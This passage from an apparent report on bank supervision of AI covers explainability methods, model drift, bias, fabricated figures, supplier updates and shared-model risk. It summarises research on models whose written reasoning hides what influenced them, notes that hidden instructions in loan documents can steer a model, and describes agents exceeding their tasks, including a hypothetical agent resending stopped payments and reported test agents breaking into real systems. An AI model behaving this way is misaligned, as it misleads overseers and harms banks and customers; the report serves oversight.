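Boosted trees are also fully visible, but their size makes them hard to understand. Suppose the model has 500 trees, and an applicant's path through each one passes through three questions. Each tree contains seven questions, because the later ones depend on the earlier answers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, cites research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. An examiner could therefore understand one tree,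 but the whole model contains 3,500 questions. The examiner could reproduce the woman's 6% by following 1,500 answers and adding up 500 numbers, but would learn almost nothing about why the model gave that figure.

A foundation model contains far more numbers, and none has a label. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, and no single one stands for time in the job. The model produces its reply piece by piece, choosing at random from the most likely next words, so the same application can lead to different replies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that even when a developer publishes all the numbers, it remains hard to assess how the model will behave.

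In the 2024 British survey, about half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attribute this to third-party models.

### Shapley values

The explanation methods that British firms most often reported using were measures of feature importance (how much each input matters to a model) and SHAP. SHAP applies an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the members and its prediction as the winnings.

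Take another applicant, whose default risk the model estimates at 12% (again, the figures are invented). Two facts about him matter: he started his job recently (A), and he has almost no savings (B). If the calculation uses neither fact, the estimated risk is 4%, the average for all applicants. It is 7% with A alone, 6% with B alone and 12% with both.

The amount A adds depends on whether B is already included. Adding A first raises the estimate from 4% to 7%, or 3 points. Adding it after B raises the estimate from 6% to 12%, or 6 points. The Shapley value of A is the average of the two, 4.5 points. B adds 2 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5 points. The two values add up to 8 points, the gap between the average applicant's 4% and this man's 12%.

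For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the estimate that uses only those inputs. The exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller one down to 1, so 3! is 6 (0! is 1 by convention). The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly that group comes before i. The second is the change in the estimate when i joins the group, and the sum runs over every possible group. With two inputs, each share is one half, as in the example. With 20 inputs, there are more than 500,000 groups for each input, so software usually takes a sample of them or, for tree models, uses a shortcut based on the trees' structure.

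These values explain a single decision, which the FSB calls local explainability. Averaging their sizes over all applicants gives a global explanation, showing which factors most influence the model overall. A refused customer wants a local explanation, while supervisors and validators mostly need a global one. For example, if time in the job dominated the decisions on 50,000 applicants, an examiner could ask whether the bank's default records justify that.

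On their own, A and B add 3 and 2 points. Another 3 points appear only when they occur together, and the method splits these evenly, giving 4.5 and 3.5. Someone who sees only those two figures can't tell that 3 of the 8 points come from the combination. The 4.5 is also not a prediction of how the estimate would change if the man stayed in his job for longer. Just leaving A out of the calculation lowers the estimate by 6 points, and a long spell in the job might lower it further.

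### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for applications similar to one person's. The software might make several thousand altered copies of the woman's application, one with slightly higher debts, another with more years in the job. It runs them through the bank's model and records the risk estimates. Then it fits a regression to the results, giving most weight to the copies that resemble her most. The regression works like a small scorecard for people like her, and might show that each extra year in the job lowers the estimated risk by half a point.

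LIME needs only the model's outputs, so a bank could use it on a vendor's score if the contract allowed thousands of queries. But LIME explains the small regression it fits to those outputs, and someone still has to check that the regression matches the real model closely enough.

A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Customers tend to find this kind of explanation the easiest to use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the example of a lender that rejected an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with £45,000. On the woman's scorecard, anyone can find the counterfactual in the row for time in the job. With boosted trees, software has to search for counterfactuals and often finds several. It might find that she would have passed with €2,000 less debt, or with six more months in the job. The bank then chooses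 which one to tell her. Neither counterfactual shows how the model works for other people, and waiting six months might improve her score without making her more likely to repay.

### When explanations conflict

These methods can disagree about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements. The researchers also applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to the same models' predictions, some of them on credit data, and found that the methods often differed in which inputs they ranked highest. No agreed test shows which explanation is right, so practitioners tended to settle the conflicts by rules of thumb, and a bank could pick the explanation it prefers.

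Much of the trouble comes from correlated inputs. Suppose a lending model uses an applicant's rent but ignores the postcode, and everyone in a postcode pays the same rent, which differs from the rent in every other postcode. The model's average estimate is 4%, and one applicant gets 8%. One version of the Shapley calculation changes each input separately. Changing the postcode doesn't affect the estimate, so rent gets all 4 percentage points of the difference and the postcode gets none. Another version uses the model's average estimate for people who share a given rent or postcode. Since everyone with this applicant's postcode also pays the same rent, either input alone raises the average to 8%, and each gets 2 points.

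Both versions apply the formula correctly. The first shows that the model doesn't use postcodes, while the second shows that people from this postcode get worse estimates. The difference matters greatly to an examiner worried about discrimination, because a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Another weakness of the first version is that it combines city-centre rents with rural postcodes, creating applicants who don't exist and on whom nobody has tested the model.

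Explanations can also change from one run to the next, because LIME makes its altered copies at random. Suppose it makes 100 copies, and the model's estimates for them typically vary by about 4 percentage points. If the true effects of two inputs are 1.5 points and 1 point, LIME would put them in the wrong order in about one run out of three. With 10,000 copies it would almost never do so. Making more copies is an easy way to fix this kind of instability, and a validator should insist on it.

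It is harder to choose how much the copies may differ from the applicant. Boosted trees produce estimates that move in steps. The model might give 6% to everyone whose debts take up between 30% and 35% of income, and 9% above that. For an applicant at 32%, LIME will show no effect from debts if the copies stay within one percentage point of her ratio, and a large effect if they range over ten. The explanation can also jump when the applicant's details change slightly, so two nearly identical applicants could get quite different reasons for the same refusal. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), whom Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that methods which alter inputs are more prone to such jumps than methods which use a model's internal slopes.

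One way to test an explanation method is to use data for which the right explanation is already known. Alonso-Robisco and Carbó (2025), in *Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?*, created artificial loan data in which they set the importance of each input. They trained hard-to-explain models to predict default and checked whether the explanation methods picked out the inputs that mattered. SHAP did better than a method that shuffles one input at a time, but its success varied a lot with the data and the model. Supervisors could ask a bank to run this test on its own explanation software, using artificial borrowers that resemble its real ones.

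The FSB suggests combining two or more explanation methods rather than relying on one. This helps if the bank chooses the methods and their settings before it sees the results, and reports where the methods disagree. Otherwise, more methods give the bank more explanations to choose from. A developer who wants to hide what a model does can also build it so that its explanations look harmless.

### The reasons a foundation model writes

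The AI agent in the car-loan example explains its own recommendation in fluent English. It might recommend refusal because the applicant's income is adequate but her time in the job is short. This looks clearer to a loan officer than a list of Shapley values, but the model may have reached its recommendation some other way.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average,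 and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an examiner shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

A loan file contains many possible hints, such as a branch manager's note that "this one looks doubtful". The note might influence the model's recommendation even though the written reasons include only income and time in the job. The bank can test for this by running the same file many times with the note and many times without it, since the model's output varies randomly between runs.

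Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and, separately, whether the second is longer than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. Since both answers can't be right, at least one of the arguments was a rationalisation. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini did this in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it in 0.04% when it reasoned at length before answering. Contradictions this obvious had become rare in the better models by 2025, but in the hint experiment the same Claude model left out an influence on its answer most of the time.

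Written reasoning seems more dependable when a model can't solve the problem without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model which needs many written steps to complete a task has difficulty keeping the important ones out of the text. This gives supervisors some reason to trust the written steps when an agent has to calculate a borrower's total debt from 12 bank statements, but less reason to trust those behind the final recommendation, which a model could probably produce from the file without writing out any reasons.

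All of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and the rates for newer ones may be better or worse. Supervisors' own guidance nevertheless reflects this uncertainty. In a June 2026 example, the FSB describes an insurer whose supplier admits that it doesn't fully understand how its model produces its outputs. The insurer makes the model set out its steps, but knows from research that these may differ from the steps the model actually takes. It therefore lets only some of its claims staff use the system and has qualified people check every output.

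Logs are better evidence than an agent's written reasoning. If the bank's log shows that the agent never fetched the credit report, the examiner has a solid finding, regardless of the written reasoning. But if the agent did fetch the report, the log can't show how much weight the model gave it. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, wrote to the FSB that it is unclear whether reasoning traces, action logs and step-by-step records count as explanations for regulatory purposes. The evidence suggests treating logs as an explanation of what an agent did, and its written reasoning as a claim that still needs testing.

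### Looking inside a foundation model

Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by studying a model's internal calculations directly. In *Circuit tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of some of the intermediate steps between the prompt and the reply.

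A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, gives a small example of a model's written explanation not matching its actual calculation. The model correctly added 36 and 59 by combining the results of two groups of internal calculations, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, which is a valid method but not the one it had used.

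The technique could become valuable to supervisors because it can check a model's stated reasons against its internal calculations, but it was far from ready for this use in 2025. The researchers got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graphs left out part of the calculation. Anthropic reported that understanding one graph could take a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A loan file may contain thousands of words, and a bank may handle thousands of files a week. The technique also needs the model's internal numbers, which most suppliers don't give to banks.

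### How much explanation should supervisors demand?

Machado says that a bank can't control a model whose behaviour it can't explain. He doesn't expect every employee to follow the mathematics, but he thinks those who make decisions should understand what drives the model's outputs. Risk managers should be able to challenge those outputs, internal auditors to review them independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for how the bank uses them.

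The scorecard meets this standard easily. Boosted trees could meet it if the bank can show, with explanation methods it has tested, that short job tenure and low savings drove the woman's 6%, and that such borrowers defaulted more often. The agent fails if it decides loans by itself, because a manager couldn't tell whether the reasons it gives are the real ones. The standard is weak because it doesn't specify how good an explanation has to be. Almost any bank can produce a chart of Shapley values, and two examiners might disagree about whether it is enough.

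Machado cites for that claim a paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who are more willing to compromise. They point out that current rules on model risk, ironically, require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. A bank must examine riskier models more closely, and a lack of explainability is one of the things that make a model risky. Some rules are stricter. For example, guidelines from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates require a bank to treat a third-party model that it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose, which would seem to rule out the agent.

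Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would first make developers justify a complex model against a simpler one, much as the ECB does for capital models. If the complex model performs "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could allow it even if it falls short of the standard for explanation, provided that the shortfall is limited and there are safeguards such as frequent stability tests and readiness to stop using the model quickly.

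In the car-loan example, suppose 300 of the 10,000 borrowers chosen by the scorecard default, against 250 of the 10,000 chosen by the boosted trees. If the bank loses 40% of each €10,000 loan that defaults, the trees save it €200,000. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A bank with a tenth as many loans might have 30 defaults against 25, a gap that luck would produce about half the time. That bank could not show that its model was unambiguously better, even if it was. The rule would therefore favour large banks, though it is hard to see how a supervisor could grant waivers on weaker evidence. The agent would probably not qualify at any bank, because its shortfall isn't limited. The paper suggests that poor explainability may confine large language models to low-risk activities.

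For models that set a bank's capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing hard-to-explain ones only for certain kinds of loan, or limiting how far they can lower the capital requirement. The Basel rules already set such a limit, called the output floor. Once it applies in full, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. In the earlier example, a model cut the capital required for €100 million of loans from €8 million to €4 million. If those loans were all the bank had, the floor would raise the requirement to €5.8 million. A stricter floor of, say, 85% for hard-to-explain models would raise it to €6.8 million. A floor protects depositors from model errors that nobody understands, but it doesn't help borrowers whom the model wrongly refuses.

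The FSB takes a similar middle position, treating explainability as a matter of degree and as a means to other goals, such as accountability. In its June 2026 draft, it accepts that a fraud model may be hard to explain if it catches more fraud, but suggests that credit decisions may need more explanation because they affect customers so much. Where explanation falls short, it says banks should add compensating controls such as extra testing and closer human review. If these can't reduce the risk to a level the bank accepts, the bank should consider a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if it performs worse. The final version, published in October 2026, keeps the preference for explainable models where appropriate, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The FSB's 12 practices are all voluntary.

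In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which one. On this argument, lenders should use models that people can read directly. In Rudin's experience, opaque models are also seldom much more accurate on data with meaningful columns such as income and debt.

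Some evidence from lending suggests that a readable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO gave entrants about 10,000 records of home-equity credit lines and asked them to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, put the difference in accuracy between the methods at about 1%, within the margin of error. This is only one dataset, and a bank with millions of records and hundreds of inputs may gain more from a complex model. Even so, the result is a good reason to expect a bank to show that it needs an opaque model before anyone debates which explanation of that model to believe.

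Rudin's argument is weaker for documents, because a points table can't read a payslip. But a bank could have a foundation model extract the woman's income and debts, an employee check them against the originals, and a scorecard make the decision. The bank would then only need to check whether the foundation model had copied the figures correctly, not explain its reasoning.

The industry objects that explanation may be the wrong thing to ask for. Google's *Applying model risk management guidance to artificial intelligence/ machine learning-based risk models* (2023) argues that continuous testing of outcomes should be the main evidence that a model is sound. It adds that explaining particular outputs may not show whether the model as a whole is fit for its purpose. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI to banks, but the point is a good one. The mortgage models of the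 2000s were not especially hard to understand, yet they were badly wrong. GFMA argues more modestly that demands for explainability shouldn't become a general barrier to opaque models when performance justifies them and the bank has suitable controls.

Google's paper covers models that detect fraud and financial crime, and explicitly excludes consumer lending and generative AI. The exclusion of lending matters because a bank often learns within weeks that a card payment was fraudulent, when the customer complains, but may need years to learn whether a car loan will be repaid. It never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

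A model can predict well for a bad reason. Suppose a boosted-tree model favours applicants from one branch because an unusually careful loan officer there used to turn away risky customers before they applied. The officer has retired, but the old loans are still performing well, so the model passes every comparison of predicted and actual defaults. Even a rough explanation of the model's output would show that the branch has a surprisingly large effect, and an examiner could ask why before the new loans start to default.

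## How do AI systems in banks fail, and would a supervisor notice?

When a bank's payment system crashes, customers complain within minutes and the supervisor soon hears about it. An AI system can also fail while it keeps running, scoring applicants or drafting credit files at its usual speed but producing wrong results. Whether anyone notices depends on what evidence the error leaves and who has a reason to look for it. Supervisors are seldom the first to see that evidence because they rely heavily on the bank's own records.

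### Drift

A model's predictions get worse as the world departs from the data it learned from, which is called drift. The US mortgage models of the 2000s failed this way, and machine learning does not prevent it. Suppose a bank trained its car-loan model when interest rates were low and 3% of borrowers with high debts defaulted. Rates then rise and 5% of such borrowers default, but the model still predicts 3%, and the software gives no warning because it is working as before.

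A bank can see straight away from its applications if a different kind of customer starts applying. If the same kind of customer becomes riskier, it has to wait for missed payments. Its collections staff will probably notice first, followed by its validators when they next compare the model's predictions with defaults. The supervisor may learn of the problem from the bank's default figures or at the next inspection, and by then the bank may have made another year of underpriced loans.

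Fraud models drift faster because criminals deliberately adapt. When criminals switch to a scam that is new to the model, it raises fewer alerts, which can look like a fall in fraud. Customers who have lost money are the first to know that fraud has not fallen.

### Bias that misprices risk

A model can be right on average but wrong about particular groups. Suppose a model gives each of a bank's 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, and 400 default, as predicted. But the default rate was 3% among the 8,000 borrowers who are employees and 8% among the 2,000 who are self-employed. The bank has overcharged the employees and undercharged the self-employed. If a rival prices more accurately and takes half the employees, the bank's default rate rises to 4.7%, although no borrower has become riskier. A validator could find the fault before the rival does by splitting the results by group.

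Bias against good borrowers is harder to find, because the bank refuses them and never learns that they would have repaid. The FSB adds that biased decisions can produce the data for later models, which then repeat the bias.

Race can influence a model's decision even when the application doesn't state the applicant's race. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small, freely available language models 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had rejected. Each application appeared twice with the same income, debts and loan. The original version gave the minority share and relative income of the actual neighbourhood, and the altered version gave those of a mostly white neighbourhood with similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the models denied the original, minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap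 was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

Mistral 7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions of an application, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood. An examiner who compared only approval rates would have missed this. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably narrow the gap and sometimes widened it. A bank would be unlikely to give a lending model a neighbourhood's minority share, so these gaps are a poor guide to what happens at real lenders, although a model might infer much the same from an address.

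A refused applicant sees only their own refusal, so finding a pattern takes data on many applicants. US law requires mortgage lenders to disclose such data, which allowed the researchers to run their experiment. For car loans, the bank itself is usually best placed to look for a pattern.

### Invented content in credit files

Because a language model chooses likely words, it can write a plausible figure that is false. In a small-business credit file, it might write that revenue grew by 12% when the accounts show 2%, or supply a number that isn't in the accounts. The false sentence reads as well as the correct ones around it, so the only way to detect the error is to compare the figure with the source document. The loan officer is the first person who could notice it, but only if they check the accounts.

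Small error rates add up over a whole file. The lending assistant in the FSB's report extracts figures with just over 80% accuracy. If a file contains 20 figures and errors are independent, 80% accuracy leaves only about 1% of files entirely correct (0.8^20). Staff who see errors that often will probably keep checking. At 98% accuracy, two thirds of files are entirely correct, and staff may stop checking even though a third still contain a mistake.

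Examiners can compare loan files with the source documents, but they read only a sample. If 2% of files contain a serious fabrication, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. The examiner might well mistake a single case for an employee's error, unless the file records which passages the AI wrote.

### Changes made by the supplier

The supplier of a foundation model can alter the model, its safety filters or the software around it without changing the model's name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists signs of such a change, including lower accuracy, refusals of requests that used to work, and output that the customer's software can't read.

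The bank's IT staff will notice unreadable output at once, but lower accuracy is much easier to miss. Suppose that after an update, a model that summarises money-laundering alerts starts describing borderline cases as low-risk. Investigators close more cases, the backlog shrinks, and every system shows normal service. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that monitoring only errors and response times can't detect a model that has become slightly wrong across many interactions.

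Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often these changes happen. They monitored 189 access points, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they flagged only shifts far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or about 0.9 per access point per year.

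The rate varied widely. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 access points, and 34 of the 37 changes they did find affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Some of the changes may have come from new hardware or software and made little difference to users. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. A bank can reduce this risk by choosing its supplier carefully, but it may not be able to find out what has changed.

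Many suppliers offer dated versions of their models that are supposed to stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI providers and found that all offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how customers could fix their software to one. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one covered by its safety evaluation. At the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one model name covered ten releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these releases, so an attentive customer could have known about them, but software that used the general name would have switched to each new release automatically.

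A bank's ordinary change controls may not catch a supplier's update, because they start when the bank itself changes something. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that after such an update, a bank suspend any affected agent until it has validated the agent again. This is sensible for an agent that helps decide loans, but the bank first has to know about the update. The FSB also warns that returning to the old version can be difficult or impossible. The supervisor will usually find out about an update only if the bank does.

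### Hidden instructions and agents that exceed their task

A language model receives both the bank's instructions and the customer's documents as text, and can't reliably distinguish between them. Someone could therefore hide instructions in a document such as a loan application to make the model treat the applicant more favourably. A person reading the page might see nothing unusual. The model's recommendation wouldn't fit the figures in the file, so a loan officer who works through those figures is likely to notice the problem first. If the officer reads only the AI's summary and the borrower later defaults, the attack may look like an ordinary bad loan.

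An AI agent can do damage without an attacker, because it can act as well as write. Suppose a bank asks an agent to clear a backlog of failed payments and gives it permission to resend them. The agent might resend payments that a compliance officer had deliberately stopped, because this clears the backlog. The resent payments would be recorded in the agent's log, which the bank's operations staff would see first. But the FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and that people can't realistically watch them all as they happen, so staff may not notice in time.

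In 2026, AI agents entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September and assessed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told their environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

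In July, OpenAI agents in another cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

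These incidents show that capable agents can cross a boundary their operators believed was secure. A bank therefore shouldn't treat a written instruction, or an untested claim that an agent is isolated, as proof that the agent will stay within its task. None of the incidents happened in a bank deployment, and a lending agent would have a different task and different tools, so they don't show how often a bank's agent would go beyond its task.

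### When several banks err together

Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse the same good applicant is 0.05^5, or about three in ten million. If all five use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. If a million good applicants applied to all five banks, independent errors would probably leave nobody without a loan, while the shared model would leave 50,000 people without one. Each bank's validation report would show the same 5% error rate in both cases, so an examiner could review all five banks separately without seeing the problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives loan approvals as an example of this risk.

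The same arithmetic applies to the banks' own losses. If n banks each make errors of typical size s, and any two banks' errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the combined error is:

s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

For ten banks with typical errors of €10 million each, the combined error is about €32 million if the errors are unrelated (correlation ρ = 0), €74 million if ρ = 0.5, and €100 million if they are identical (ρ = 1). Adding more banks spreads the unrelated part of the risk but not the shared part. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) similarly argues that some risk remains however many AI agents use the same foundation model.

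Buying AI models from different suppliers protects a bank against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even when they came from different developers.

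Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview (0.75^20). With one shared model, 75% would have had none. When each employer picked a language model at random, the figure was still around 20%, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable. Unlike these employers, a bank can approve everyone who meets its standard, but a borrower refused by one bank could still be refused by the others.

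Making every bank use a different model would have costs too. In another version of the simulation, in which each employer could hire only one person, employers did best with the latest models because the benefit of their accuracy outweighed the harm from their similarity. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can worsen a group's decisions overall even if it is more accurate for each member alone. It is not yet known which effect is stronger in bank lending.

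Banks that use different models could still make the same errors if they share a template. Li (2026), in *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market*, tested this with AI borrowers from three families of small models. In each market, 15 borrowers repeatedly chose whether to borrow more, sell collateral to repay debt, or do nothing. In some markets, they all saw these options in the same order. The order contained no useful information, yet markets that listed borrowing first ended with 58% more debt than those that listed repayment first, and their losses in a simulated fall in prices were about four times as large. There were only four markets of each kind, and one model family did most of the borrowing. Still, a popular vendor's template could plausibly push several banks' agents in the same direction.

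A shared model does not always produce identical behaviour. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. Simple algorithms that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound. Identical language models with identical instructions never withdrew from a sound fund, and when the fund's condition was middling, some withdrew and others did not. This is reassuring about mass withdrawals but less so about lending errors, because the models differed over what other investors would do, and banks reading the same payslip have no such reason to differ.

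The risk is more than theoretical because the supply of AI models is concentrated. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the three largest providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms reported. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), ECB research from November 2026 found that institutions using the same technology can face shared risks even when they use it for different tasks.

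A supervisor is better placed than any bank to see whether AI systems at different banks fail in the same way, but only if it compares banks. The Recursive, a news site, describes a hypothetical case in which two banks use the same foundation model to detect money laundering. One supervisory team focuses on dependence on the supplier and the other on validation, and they reach different conclusions. Both reviews could be reasonable even if neither team asked whether the two banks miss the same criminals. To find out, the supervisor would have to know which banks use the model and give them all the same test cases.

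### Which failures become known

Few AI failures at banks are public. Supervisors generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, and banks have little reason to publicise mistakes that customers haven't noticed. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. In August, after the workers' union said that calls were increasing, the bank reversed the decision and admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the staff. The same year, the student lender Earnest, which is not a bank, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. One claim was that its lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the default rates of their colleges. The public record is too short to show how often banks' AI fails, and it overrepresents failures that outsiders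 could see.

Banks must report some incidents to their supervisors. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required this for major technology incidents since January 2025. An incident generally counts as major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss or crosses at least two thresholds. The thresholds include more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function and a cost above €100,000. The bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. US banks must notify their federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their operations, or is reasonably likely to.

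DORA's incident rules suit a fraud model that goes offline for three hours. They probably don't cover a lending model that predicts 3% defaults when the truth is 5%, however much money the bank loses. DORA defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a bank's systems, and this model is running just as the bank built it. The case is less clear when an AI agent makes wrong entries in customers' records, because they damage the integrity of the bank's data.

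Some reporting duties are broader, though a bank can report only the errors it has found. The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI. These can include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so the duty could cover a credit-scoring model that discriminates. British banks must tell the PRA about anything it would reasonably expect to be told, which could include a serious model error.

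When an error causes no outage, supervisors depend mainly on default figures, complaints, inspections and the bank's own validators to reveal it, which can take years. The US bank Wells Fargo disclosed in 2018 that a tool for deciding which struggling homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms had miscalculated lawyers' fees. The tool was ordinary software, not AI, and the errors dated back to 2010. The bank had wrongly denied or failed to offer help to about 870 customers, and about 545 of them lost their homes.

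## Can supervisors reach models and data held by outside suppliers?

A supervisor who suspects an error in a bank's model can ask the bank for the files, but the bank may never have had them if an outside company runs the model. Supervisors in the EU, the UK and the US have legal powers over banks' suppliers, but lawmakers designed these powers mainly for outages and security failures at companies that deal directly with banks. The developer of a foundation model may be several contracts away from the bank. No supervisor is publicly known to have used these powers to examine a foundation model in a bank's critical process, though examinations are usually confidential.

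### The companies behind one loan decision

Suppose the bank in the car-loan example bought its AI agent from a software vendor. The vendor's program takes the woman's application, adds a credit report from a data supplier, and sends the file to a foundation model. A developer trained the model, and a cloud host runs it. The recommendation comes back to the bank through the vendor's program.

| Company | What it holds | What the bank can usually see |
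|---|---|---|
| Bank | Loan files, its own settings, repayment records | Everything |
| Software vendor | The program, its instructions to the model, logs | The output, plus any logs and documents the contract provides |
| Model developer | Training data, weights (the numbers the model learned), safety filters, test results | Published documentation |
| Cloud host | The computers and records of who used them | Security certificates, service statistics, the region where the data are |
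| Data supplier | Credit histories from many lenders | The report on each applicant |

The bank may have contracts only with the vendor and the data supplier, in which case it can't demand documents from the model's developer. The vendor is the developer's customer, but an ordinary customer gets little beyond the published documentation. Updates also reach the bank through the vendor, which may not mention that the model behind its product has changed. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) points out that a financial institution has to consider its dependence on a model developer even when its contract is with another software supplier.

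Some companies fill more than one of these roles. Google develops foundation models and also rents out cloud computing, and Microsoft's cloud hosts models from OpenAI. A bank that buys everything from one such company has fewer contracts to manage, but a single outage or dispute could cut off its access to both the model and the computers.

Long supply chains can also hide how much banks depend on the same company. Suppose ten banks buy lending software from five vendors, with two banks using each. Their supplier lists look varied, but if four of the vendors rely on the same foundation model, its failure would disrupt lending at eight banks. A supervisor could discover this shared dependence by combining the banks' lists only if the lists also name the vendors' own suppliers.

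### What each level of access can establish

An examiner who can only send queries to a model can test whether its recommendation changes when, say, the applicant's address changes. Queries are much less useful for finding rare faults. If 3,000 realistic test cases produce no serious error, the examiner can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below about 0.1%. At a bank that screens a million payments a day, that rate would still allow up to about 1,000 serious errors daily.

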